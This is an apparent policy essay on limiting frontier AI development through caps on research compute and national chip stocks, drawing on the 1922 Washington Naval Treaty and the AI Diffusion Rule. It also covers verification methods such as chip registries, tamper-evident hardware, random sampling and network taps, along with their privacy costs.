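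In the paper's example, a company begins with 66% of its compute on capability work: 64% for research and development, including training, and 2% for customer traffic that the company later trains on. The cap cuts capability work to 20%. Customers' share rises from 19% to 51%, while the shares for misuse checks and for safety and other non-capability research each rise from 4% to 11%.

A model by Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli uses, gives a rough idea of the effect. It differs from Cotra's formula only in its exponents, which are 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. If the company's total compute and its research labour stayed the same, cutting the research share from 66% to 20% would slow progress to 58% of its former pace. The cap would slow progress more if AI systems did more of the research, because they would run on the capped chips and labour would fall as well. If they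 did all of it, progress would slow to 30% of its former pace.

A percentage cap allows more research compute as companies buy more chips. A company that grew as fast as the world's compute, 2.6-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, would regain its pre-cap amount of research compute after about 15 months. Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover and would use the time to put a more durable agreement in place.

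Companies would have a strong incentive to relabel capability research as something else. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, would rather count some harmless work as capability research than let real capability research through. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* tries to avoid the problem by requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on serving customers and 25% on safety research, leaving 5% for capabilities. Companies would have to publish the results of the safety research and most of its code, so a company that counted capability research as safety research would pay for all of it and give the findings to its competitors. Companies would also have to stop buying AI-generated data and stop training on customers' conversations, because otherwise they could have outsiders do their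 research.

Another option is to make companies wait before they use a new model for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates a compute cap as about as good as a delay or slightly better, because the cap works immediately while more of the delay's benefit comes later. The paper favors combining the two. Either rule requires accounting for all of a company's compute, since the company could otherwise break the rule on unmonitored chips, as *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) points out.

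Economic modelling also suggests that cutting capability research may add little safety. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. In its model, if full-speed development carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule tested that also cut capability research lowered it by less than one further percentage point. But the model limits how long a regulator may delay any capability, so it is of limited use for judging a treaty whose purpose is a long delay.

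### What uniform limits do to a compute lead

A uniform training cap prevents a compute-rich state from building a larger model than other states can, but the state keeps its chips. Companies headquartered in the United States hold about 15 times as much compute as those headquartered in China. If both countries used all of this compute on training runs at the 10²⁴ FLOP limit, the United States could complete roughly 490,000 a year and China 31,000. Once both had equally good models, the United States could also run about 15 times as many copies.

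A uniform cap on the research share doesn't change the ratio between the two countries either. If every company in both countries went from 66% to 20%, American research compute would still be 15 times China's. The ratio changes only if the cap binds one side alone. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one and argues that this leaves room for a slowdown. At that ratio, if American companies cut their share to 20% and Chinese companies stayed at 66%, the United States would still have 2.7 times as much research compute as China. China could sign either kind of uniform limit and remain just as far behind in chips, so if it wants a smaller gap, it has reason to ask for limits on national totals as well.

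## Limits on a country's total compute or its share

Limits on national totals restrict how many chips each side has, which training caps do not. Aarne and Petrie include both kinds of limit in their list of balance-of-power guarantees. The list starts with caps on a model's size, training data or training FLOP. These caps might weaken the feedback loop enough to reassure both sides, though the state with more chips could still run more AI researchers.

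A second option is a cap on the total data-centre compute a state has deployed, which would limit how many AI researchers it can run. Aarne and Petrie think states could verify this by tracking chips through the supply chain, without the special processors (flexHEGs) that some other guarantees need. Inspectors would have to know where the chips are but not what they are being used for. This cap would also address a weakness in a third option, a limit on how capable models may be. Under that limit alone, two states could have equally good models while one of them ran many more copies.

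### Four rules in one imaginary world

Suppose the world has 100 units of compute. The leader holds 75, the follower 15 and everyone else 10. A treaty could limit the leader in at least four ways.

A fixed stock cap limits how much compute each party may hold. Inspectors count only that party's chips, and its allowance doesn't depend on what a rival does. If the cap were 45 units for everyone, the leader, with 75 units, would have to get rid of 30, while the follower, with 15, could triple its stock. Both would then try to get more out of each unit counted. If the treaty counted chips, they would buy faster ones. If it counted peak arithmetic speed, they would buy chips with more memory, which are better at inference.

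A share cap limits one holder's fraction of the world total. That total includes the leader's own chips, which makes the rule stricter than it looks. If the leader holds L and everyone else together holds R, a cap of s means

L ÷ (L + R) ≤ s, or L ≤ R × s ÷ (1 − s).

A 50% cap on a country's share of the world's compute stops the leading country from holding more than all others combined, and a 60% cap lets it hold up to one and a half times as much as they do. To check compliance, inspectors need to know how much compute every country has, including those that haven't signed the agreement. The leading country may add compute whenever other countries do, so it has a reason to supply compute to friendly countries.

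A leader-to-follower ratio compares only the two largest stocks. Under a 5:3 rule, the leader may hold at most five units for every three that the follower holds. The follower can then limit the leader by not building. It also has an unusually strong reason to hide chips, because each hidden unit adds to its own strength and lowers the leader's allowance by 1.67 units. The leader, in contrast, will want inspectors to count every chip that the follower has smuggled in or rented abroad. The median estimate of smuggling into China is about 660,000 H100e, and counting those chips would raise the United States' allowance by 1.1 million H100e.

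A growth limit restricts how much compute each party adds in a year. A percentage limit preserves the existing ratio if both sides grow as fast as allowed. At 50% a year, a leader starting with 75 units and a follower starting with 15 would have 253 and 51 after three years, still five to one, and a country that started with nothing could never buy a chip. An equal allowance in units narrows the ratio. If each side could add 15 units a year, they would have 120 and 60 after three years, or two to one. Either version encourages every party to buy as much as possible before the limit takes effect.

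| Rule | What inspectors count | Who must stop buying | Main incentive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stock cap of 45 units each | Each party's own stock | The leader, which must also scrap 30 | Improve whatever the unit of measurement misses |
| Share cap of 50% | Every stock in the world | The leader, until the others hold 75 together | Help friendly countries buy chips |
| Ratio of 5:3 | The two largest stocks | The leader, until the follower holds 45 | For the follower, hide chips or stop building |
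| Growth limit of 50% a year | Each party's net additions | Anyone who has used up the year's allowance | Buy before the starting date |

### How long the leader would wait

Under a 5:3 ratio, a follower with 15 units entitles the leader to 25. The leader could comply on the first day only by scrapping 50 of its 75 units. A treaty would more likely let it keep them and stand still until the follower reached 45. If the follower's stock doubles every six months, that takes

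6 × log₂(45 ÷ 15) ≈ 9.5 months.

The world's stock of AI compute has been growing about 2.6-fold a year, which means it doubles in a little under nine months, more slowly than the six months assumed above. If the follower grew at that pace, the leader would have to wait nearly 14 months before adding compute. After that, it could add five units for every three the follower added, which would keep the ratio constant but widen the gap in units again.

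A 50% share cap also holds the leader at 75 units until the rest of the world has 75. If everyone else doubles every six months, they get there from 25 in the same 9.5 months, with 45 units for the follower and 30 for the others. The match is a coincidence of these numbers and disappears if the others grow at different speeds. If only the follower grows, it needs 65 units, which takes 12.7 months and brings it almost level with the leader. If only third countries grow, they need 60 units, which takes 15.5 months and leaves the follower with a fifth of the leader's compute. A leader could therefore satisfy a share cap by selling chips to its allies and none to its rival. Such a cap would somewhat reduce smaller countries' dependence but do little for a rival that fears the leader.

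In reality, China would start further behind. The United States has about seven times as much compute by location. If the United States stopped growing, China would have to grow 4.2-fold to reach 5:3, which would take about 18 months at the world's recent pace. By companies' headquarters, the American lead is about 15 to one, and reaching 5:3 would take 28 months. The ten-month difference in how long the United States would have to stop growing comes entirely from the definition of "a country's compute".

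These waiting times also assume that the follower can get the chips. American export controls keep China from buying many advanced chips abroad, so a ratio would give the United States a reason to sell chips to the country it is trying to stay ahead of. China might not buy them, since it has already held up large-scale imports of Nvidia's H200. A government that wanted to protect its own chipmakers, or to keep the United States waiting, could leave its allowance unused for years. Negotiators could prevent such a delay by putting a time limit on the standstill or giving each side a fixed limit instead of a ratio.

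A limit on chips also leaves any lead in algorithms intact. American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, according to *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026). Suppose, as an upper bound, that the whole lead comes from better algorithms, and that algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. The leader's 75 units would then do the work of about 142, so a 5:3 ratio in chips would be about 3:1 in effective compute until theft or published research closed the gap.

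### The Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to cap their stocks of battleships, then the most important weapon at sea. Their treaty, printed in Papers Relating to the Foreign Relations of the United States as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), is the closest precedent for a cap on national compute. It set fixed caps chosen to produce a ratio. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) in the long run, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each, which gave the three largest navies a ratio of 5:5:3. Japan had wanted 10:10:7, and the US Navy 10:10:5.

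The treaty fixed the numbers, so Japan could not limit the American fleet by building less. It also limited each ship to 35,000 tons and its guns to 16 inches. An AI agreement might similarly combine a stock cap with a training cap.

The negotiators listed by name the capital ships each navy could keep, with 18 for the United States, 22 for Britain and 10 for Japan. Apart from a few agreed exceptions, those three powers had to dispose of every other capital ship, built or under construction. They had six months to strip each ship of its guns, ammunition, radio and other fighting equipment, and 18 months to sink it, break it up or convert it into a target. With a few exceptions, no party could start building a capital ship for ten years, and later ones could only replace ships at least 20 years old.

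Other articles dealt with measurement and evasion. A ton was 2,240 pounds, and navies had to weigh new ships fully equipped but without fuel or reserve boiler water. No party could give or sell a warship to a foreign navy, and any warship it built for a country outside the treaty had to respect the same size limits. A compute treaty would need similar rules for chips that a party exports to friendly countries or rents from them. The naval treaty had no inspectors, and parties only had to tell one another when they started and finished each replacement ship and how big it was.

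The caps benefited both stronger and weaker naval powers. Japan's navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, saw that if Japan accepted limits, the Americans would have to shrink their fleet too, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* says that Britain's prime minister, David Lloyd George, dreaded a building race against a country with far greater resources. Even the United States may have gained, because Congress was unlikely to pay for all the ships the US Navy had planned, and without a treaty Japan might well have built past 60% of American strength.

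The three navies scrapped ships and stopped building battleships, but competition moved to ships that the treaty restricted less. Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes that the treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines. The powers began a new race in cruisers and had to negotiate again in 1927 and 1930. The treaty capped aircraft carriers but let each party convert two capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers. Japan's *Akagi* and *Kaga*, which both began as capital ships, took part in the 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor, where the main targets were battleships of the kind the treaty had regulated.

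The system ended because Japan was dissatisfied with it. The National Interest argues that Japan drew strategic benefits from the limits but that its naval leaders objected to them and wanted an arms race. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* describes Japan's growing dissatisfaction with its status under the 1930 agreement. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice, and the Washington limits lapsed at the end of 1936. The caps had slowed one kind of competition for more than a decade but had not resolved the underlying dispute.

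Three differences make compute harder to cap than battleships. To begin with, the ratio of 1922 roughly matched the fleets that the parties kept. Japan's listed ships came to about 60% of the American tonnage on the first day, so nobody had to wait for anyone to catch up. A compute treaty that froze the present position would set a ratio of seven or 15 to one, and Japan resented five to three. A treaty that adopted 5:3 would have to change the balance as well as freeze it. (Plan A aims at a similar balance between the United States and China, but only by 2040.)

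Compute also grows much faster than a navy. The 1922 naval treaty scheduled a conference on new technology after eight years. At the recent pace, the world's compute would grow about 2,000-fold in that time. Warships took years to build, whereas Finke notes that one developer finished a frontier data centre in around four months. A party that abandoned a compute cap could therefore gain on the others much sooner than one that abandoned the naval treaty.

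The last difference is that the same chips that train military AI also serve companies and hospitals. A battleship had no civilian use, so a country that gave one up lost little except military strength and some work for its shipyards.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States has since written quotas for other countries' compute, though it did so alone and for nearly the opposite purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export-control office, published them in the last days of the Biden administration in its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The rule would have required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions depending on the destination.

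The rule divided countries into three groups, which commentators call tiers. Companies from 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could generally buy chips for use in those countries without a licence if they certified that they met certain conditions. Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as China and Russia, remained almost completely cut off. Every other country fell into the middle group, where the quotas applied.

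Each country in the middle group could receive chips with a combined "total processing performance" (TPP) of up to 790 million between 2025 and 2027. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100's TPP is 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the quota came to roughly 50,000 H100s. A government that gave the United States suitable security assurances could get up to twice as much.

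Some purchases did not count towards the quota. Any buyer could import about 1,700 H100e a year by filing a notification, without a licence. Thirty such buyers could together have imported as much in one year as a country's quota allowed over three. Companies that passed a strict security review had separate allowances in each country, which rose from 40,000 H100e in early 2025 to 100,000 at the end of that year, 270,000 at the end of 2026 and 320,000 in 2027. Several companies could hold such allowances in the same country. The Bureau set the figures about 12 months, or one generation, behind the clusters it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

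The rule also capped the share of a company's AI compute that could be placed in certain countries. A large cloud company from the United States or a partner country could get a single authorisation to build data centres in most of the world. In return, it had to keep at least 75% of its AI compute in the trusted group and could put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. An American company also had to keep at least half at home. With a million H100e, for example, it could place at most 70,000 in Malaysia. Because the limits applied only to location, they would not have stopped a few American companies from owning most of the compute.

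The Bureau cited American technological leadership and the risk of theft or diversion to China as reasons for the quotas. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) stated more bluntly that the world's AI should run "on American rails". Caps of this kind protect the leading country's advantage because they limit other countries' compute but not its own, and the capped countries have no vote on the limits.

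A fixed country quota also becomes a smaller share of the world's computing power as the industry grows. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calculates that a quota of 50,000 H100s would cover about 13,000 of Nvidia's newer GB300s, and perhaps 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. The country would have the same computing power either way, while everyone without a quota would be adding more. The computing power of 50,000 H100s was 0.25% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If the stock keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the same amount will be about 0.04% by the end of 2027.

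CSIS expected the capped countries to try to escape the limits. They could seek promotion to the first tier, turn to China or work together to build a less advanced AI industry that Washington did not control. The rule exempted models with published weights, which would have encouraged these countries to rely on open models, many of them Chinese. It also put Poland and the Baltic states in the second tier despite their support for American security policy. Malaysia had the most to lose, because developers there planned to expand data centre capacity from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027.

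None of these predictions was properly tested. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by reducing them to second-tier status. Technology companies and foreign governments had complained about the rule, according to the Associated Press's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* (2025).

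The Bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal repeal, but the text remained in the regulations more than a year later. CustomsMobile's *Data Center VEU Authorization Guidelines*, a copy of the regulations checked in late August 2026, includes the 25%, 7% and 50% limits and a duty to report chip holdings twice a year.

A later American rule uses a ratio. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed sales of the H200 and similar chips to China case by case. An exporter must certify, among other things, that its shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half its shipments of that chip to customers in the United States. The limit applies to sales of each chip separately, so the two countries' total stocks could be in a very different ratio. Once American buyers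 move on to faster chips that the rule does not open to China, the Chinese allowance for the older ones stops growing.

The American rules show that officials can turn a policy into a quota in units of chip performance and tie it to a place, an owner or a rival's purchases. They are less useful as evidence about diplomacy, because one government wrote them and could drop them at will. The reaction to the Diffusion Rule suggests that countries resent quotas imposed by others, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would honour limits they had negotiated themselves.

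### The "count-and-cap" objection

Some critics think that any treaty of this sort starts from a mistake. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that arms control works by counting weapons and capping them, while AI is a general-purpose capability. One model can write a legal brief in the morning, a phishing campaign at noon and help to design a protein in the evening, and an inspector would see no change in the inventory. States compete over chip time, model weights, engineers and electricity, and Dodge and Hochberg think inspectors can neither check nor cap any of these. (A note at the end of the article discloses that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument, from a conversation with one of the authors.)

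Dodge and Hochberg also object that American courts and agencies would hold American companies to a treaty, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that its own companies ignored it. They argue that China gains from anything that slows everyone down because it is behind in chips and models. They want the United States and its allies to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and expertise, and to develop AI as fast as possible themselves.

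The best reply is that a cap on compute does not require anyone to sort good uses from bad ones. Inspectors would count chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make. The naval powers likewise limited battleships without asking what each one was for. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say the hardware chokepoints are real, and their own policy depends on knowing where the chips go. If American officials can track chips well enough to keep them from China, a treaty body with access to the factories and the declared sites should be able to produce at least a rough count.

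Their evidence of leaks also counts against both policies. They point out that Singapore charged three men over servers with restricted Nvidia chips, and that at least eleven Chinese organisations sought access to such chips through cloud services. But these leaks happened under export controls, which Chinese buyers had strong reason to evade and no duty to help enforce. A treaty could require China to declare its holdings and admit inspectors. It would still have trouble tracking chips that China makes for itself, since foreign customs records would not show them. That problem will grow as China's chip industry does. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that the West's chokepoints have a half-life of five to ten years.

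The complaint that limits favour China is partly right, because a ratio or an equal stock cap is meant to favour the country that is behind. Aarne and Petrie note that the parties would also have to agree on which balance of power to preserve, which could be difficult. Lloyd George could accept parity because he expected the Americans to outbuild Britain. The United States already acquires most of the world's new compute and has no comparable fear of being outbuilt in chips. It would need another reason to agree, such as a slower race or protection against a Chinese attack on its data centres.

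Because AI is general-purpose, a country would give up a lot by accepting a cap, though this does not make a cap impossible. A leader that added no compute for 18 months while its rival caught up would go without new capacity for medicine, business and science as well as for weapons and AI research. Negotiators could reduce this loss by exempting the chips that serve customers, but a company can switch those chips to research almost at once. Inspectors would then have to monitor how the exempt chips were used, and Dodge and Hochberg's point about the unchanged inventory would apply in full.

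## Counting chips and inspecting data centres

Inspectors can check a cap on a country's chips by counting them. To check a cap on training or research, they also need to know what the chips are being used for, which is much harder to establish. Scher and colleagues rely on both kinds of check, because MIRI's draft would move chips into declared sites and then limit what developers may run there.

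### From the factory to the data centre

Counting is feasible mainly because few companies can make AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, which do the arithmetic. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print their circuits. Two or three companies dominate the high-bandwidth memory that sits beside the processor. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a 2023 count of fewer than two dozen factories able to make chips finer than 14 nanometres.

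Inspectors would record how many AI chips each factory makes. AI chips have large memory and special circuits for multiplying matrices, which distinguish them from the phone chips made in the same factories. Inspectors could also check the total against deliveries of memory and the records of the firms that package the chips and build the servers. To hide output, a manufacturer would then need several other companies to falsify their records too.

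A registry would then record each chip's successive owners until the chip was destroyed. Ansari rates such registries as "near-term", meaning that they need engineering work but no fundamental research. American rules already cover part of this process. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, a July 2026 post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the January rules that opened some chip sales to China require chipmakers to verify their customers' identity and physical security. An outside laboratory must also confirm that the chips are no faster than the maker reported.

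At the data centre, inspectors would check the chips against the registry and install cameras to make sure none are removed. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), they could start immediately if the host country lets them in. The drawback is labour, because inspectors would have to visit every site repeatedly.

Chips can also help prove their location. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond and nothing travels faster, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be within 150 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

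Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) describes Nvidia's plan to require location checks from smaller cloud companies outside the United States. Nvidia has given no start date, and CSET, a research centre in Washington, estimates that the checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best. That is accurate enough to show that a chip has left Malaysia for China, but not that it has moved from a declared building to an undeclared one nearby, so inspectors would still have to visit.

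### Chips that are already out there

Factory records help less with the millions of chips already delivered, some of them by smugglers. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, concludes that smuggling into China has probably been large enough to significantly undermine American export controls.

Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, has the most specific scheme for finding existing chips. Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text but is not a co-author, explains the scheme in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). The United States and China would order chip companies to sell only to licensed customers and would send auditors to the factories. The two countries would locate the biggest data centres by their size and power use, and trace the remaining chips through sales records. They would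 then move nearly all chips into licensed data centres called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could inspect.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States and China could track down 98.5% of existing chips this way. No one could do so today, since Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the number of chips smuggled into China differ by more than half of the country's estimated total stock. China's cooperation would narrow that range a great deal, because Chinese officials can question buyers and search buildings, but the United States would have to judge how thoroughly they had searched.

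How much the missing 1.5% matters depends on what everyone else is doing. In one branch of the Plan A scenario, a hidden project has about 500,000 H100e in 2029. At 50% utilisation, those chips could repeat the Grok 4 training run in 12 days. The world would have about 200 million H100e by then, half of them used for AI research, so the hidden project would have far less compute than its monitored rivals. The AI Futures Project calculates that the hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage. That calculation assumes the project gains little from other people's better algorithms, which is a strong assumption because the plan involves publishing AI research.

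Intelligence agencies would keep looking for undeclared sites. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by UN advisers, notes that large clusters are easier to monitor than data or algorithms because of their physical size. Satellites can detect their heat, and grid records can show their electricity use. Both methods work less well for smaller sites.

### When a count is not enough

Chips count the same towards a stock cap, a share cap or a ratio whether they are training models, serving customers or in storage. A training cap requires inspectors to know how many operations went into a model and whether several jobs were parts of one run. A limit on the research share also requires them to know the purpose of each job, because a job for a customer and a job for a research team can look the same at the hardware level.

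Ansari sorted 20 proposed mechanisms by how close they are to use. The ones that count and locate chips are mostly ready or nearly so, while the ones that would prove what the chips did mostly still need research.

| What inspectors want to know | Method | Ansari's rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How many chips a declared site holds | Physical inspection | Deployable now |
| Whether a large site is running | Power monitoring | Deployable now |
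| Who owns each chip | Chip registry | Near-term |
| Roughly where a chip is | Timed replies | Near-term |
| How many operations a chip has performed | Tamper-resistant meter on the chip | Requires R&D |
| How a developer trained a model | Cryptographic proof of training | Requires R&D |

Power readings can't distinguish AI training from, say, a climate simulation. Software that also analyses network traffic and processor activity has recognised AI training with 95% accuracy in tests. But those tests took place in cooperative data centres, and nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator trying to fool it.

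Dean and Larsen face the same problem with company logs. They concede that the basic version of their scheme for limiting research compute isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown. They estimate that further auditing measures could keep the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's compute, a company with a 20% cap on capability research could be using 26% for it.

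### What chips can prove

Nvidia's H100 already has some of the necessary parts. It counts its own operations and memory accesses, and it has a secret key, built in at the factory, for signing statements about the software it is running. In principle, a developer could use these features to prove something about a job without revealing the model.

In practice the proof covers very little. Ansari found that the protected mode did not yet support jobs spread over many chips, whereas frontier training uses thousands. The operation counters are for debugging, and someone who controls the chip's built-in software can access them. Nvidia also designed these features for cloud computing, so they don't protect the processor from an owner with physical access, which a government that wanted to break a treaty would have. China would also worry that Nvidia, as the American maker of the chips, could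 help an American data centre forge its statements.

A flexHEG is meant to solve these problems with a second processor. This "guarantee processor" sits in a sealed case with the AI chip and monitors all instructions and data that go in or out. It can count operations, record a fingerprint of the training data and sign a report that outsiders can check. It could also prove that a developer did not do something, by accounting for all of the chip's work. If anyone opens the case, the device erases its keys and may blow fuses that disable it permanently.

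When Ansari reviewed the field in April 2026, nobody had built a flexHEG and tested it against physical attack. Ansari argues that the device need not be unbreakable, because for a treaty it matters mainly that attacks leave traces. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard. A state laboratory could probably defeat a few chips, but attacking thousands one by one would be impractically expensive. A weakness that someone introduces during design or manufacture is a more serious danger, since every chip in the production run would have it.

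For this reason Aarne and Petrie pay close attention to who designs and makes the devices. Rival countries could examine an existing design together or start a new one. If they didn't trust each other enough for that, they could fit each device with two guarantee processors, one from each side, and have it lock whenever the two gave different results. That might raise the cost of the security parts from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. During production, staff from each bloc would watch the factory, and inspectors would send chips in tamper-evident packaging to randomly chosen testing sites.

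### Testing one device in a thousand

Inspectors would also pull out a small random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, for much more thorough tests. Suppose that a country has slipped *n* altered devices into production and that inspectors test a fraction *p* of the output. Each altered device escapes the sample with probability 1 − *p*, so the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

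With 1,000 altered devices and one test per 1,000, this is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (In a footnote, Aarne and Petrie describe the formula as the chance that inspectors sample none of the altered devices. It is the chance that they sample at least one, and the 63% is right.)

Larger batches are much riskier for the cheat. Inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching a batch of 3,000 altered devices, but only a 10% chance of catching a batch of 100. To have a 95% chance of catching a batch of 1,000, they would have to test three in every 1,000 devices. These figures assume that the test always recognises an altered device. If it worked only half the time, the chance of catching a batch of 1,000 would fall from 63% to 39%.

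Sampling is therefore a good defence against a secret training project, which needs many chips, but a poor one against model theft. Aarne and Petrie point out that one compromised device might be enough to extract a powerful model, and inspectors who test one device in 1,000 would almost certainly miss it. To prevent theft, inspectors would have to rely on guards, cameras and limits on what can leave the building.

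### How long the bottleneck may last

Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work had begun in April 2026, the mechanisms would be widespread between late 2031 and early 2034. A few governments can impose such a design on everyone because chipmaking is concentrated, but Ansari expects that concentration to erode by about 2032 in a pessimistic case and 2036 in an optimistic one. These rough dates leave little or no time between the mechanisms becoming widespread and the concentration eroding.

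China is the main reason to expect chipmaking to become less concentrated. Chan (2026) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that China was pursuing every layer of AI, from chips to applications. How much this hurts a treaty depends on whether China has signed it. If China stayed out, its factories would produce chips that nobody counts, but if it joined, inspectors could visit them as they would TSMC's. Having more factories to inspect would make the work slower and more expensive, though large chip plants are hard to hide.

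Better algorithms and distributed training may be a bigger threat to counting than new factories, because both make a small number of uncounted chips more useful. Ansari thinks that if distributed training keeps improving, large training runs could become physically undetectable within a decade.

### Checking the building instead of the chip

Some researchers want to install checks in the data centre itself to avoid the long wait for new chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a tap on every cable between a cluster and the outside world. The taps would compute a short mathematical fingerprint of all the data passing through. An auditor could later demand the original data from any moment, and the operator couldn't substitute harmless data because the fingerprint wouldn't match.

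The auditor would then rerun the job on a separate set of machines. If the operator truthfully reported the model, the questions and the answers, the rerun should produce the same answers. The auditor needs to check only a small random sample, and the arithmetic is the same as for altered devices. An auditor who reruns one job in 1,000 has a 63% chance of catching an operator who has lied about 1,000 jobs.

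Network taps are cheap to install where a data centre connects to outside networks. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* (Cankaya) estimates their upfront cost at less than 0.01% of the data centre's. Tapping traffic inside the building is harder because the chips exchange far more data with one another than with the outside.

Plan A would use this difference to limit training, by removing the fast network between racks of chips. A rack that serves customers sends and receives perhaps a few megabytes a second. Ordinary training requires racks to exchange updates as large as the model. At 10 megabytes a second, one update for a model with a trillion parameters (at one byte each) would take about 28 hours. Checking this limit doesn't require anyone to read the data. But some newer training methods exchange much less data, and nobody has shown how well they would work at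 the scale of a frontier data centre.

Alexander's account of Plan A estimates that such a system could be ready in one or two years. (Alexander has recommended grants to groups developing the technology.) *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from Oxford, estimates that it would take "a few years" of serious effort. Both estimates are shorter than Ansari's timetable for secure chips, largely because engineers can add taps to existing data centres.

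None of these verification tools was ready by December 2026. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down and using inspectors and satellites to check that they stayed off. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work. A country could therefore sign a training cap before the tools exist, but it would cost far more because permitted work would probably have to stop too.

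### Who else could read the data

Governments could also use the same taps to see what their citizens are doing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan would make nearly all AI use physically available to governments as readable text. Plan A predicts that people will do most of their work through AI, so a government with access to the taps could read business plans, political strategy and private conversations. People couldn't avoid this by running a new model at home, because Plan A also bans new advanced models with downloadable weights.

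Plan A would protect some privacy by running certain services under "zero data retention", which means that nobody stores the user's questions or the answers. According to the critique, the plan caps these services at 100,000 H100e worldwide and allows up to 100 million more to run under a weaker, probabilistic form of the promise. Up to 100 billion H100e could run without either. If the world used all three allowances in full, 99.9% of its compute would have neither protection. The critique adds that Plan A has an elaborate mechanism to stop countries from leaving the deal but nothing comparable to stop them from dropping the privacy rules.

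One of Plan A's authors replied in the comments that surveillance would be worse under most of the alternatives, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know less about how it worked. The author also said that Plan A would still work tolerably well without the ban on open models and with much more zero-retention use, but conceded that governments might start with Plan A and slide into a more authoritarian version. Another commenter asked why the two governments wouldn't choose that version from the start, since they could agree to keep the inspections and leave out the privacy protections.

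Alexander defends the chip rules by comparing them with American controls on medicines such as Xanax. Factories and pharmacies must register and accept inspections, and most other people hardly notice. The chip rules would cover chips that cost around $40,000 each and exempt laptops and phones, at least until consumer hardware production had roughly doubled. He also points out that OpenAI already has staff who review alarming chats and discuss whether to call the police.

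This is a good defence of registries and factory inspections, which show a government who owns a chip but not what anyone types into it. It doesn't fully answer the objection to taps. OpenAI's reviews show that companies can already read chats, but a treaty requiring readable access at nearly every large data centre would give governments a much greater opportunity to do so. A cap on the stock of chips doesn't require such access. For a cap on use, the risk depends on whether auditors can check a job without seeing its contents, and the tools for that are among the least developed.

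### What inspection reveals to a rival

Governments also have their own secrets to protect. In early 1963 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered the United States three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. As Daley (2026) explains in *Proving the Negative*, instruments couldn't always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors had to go and look, but every visit was also an opportunity to spy. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

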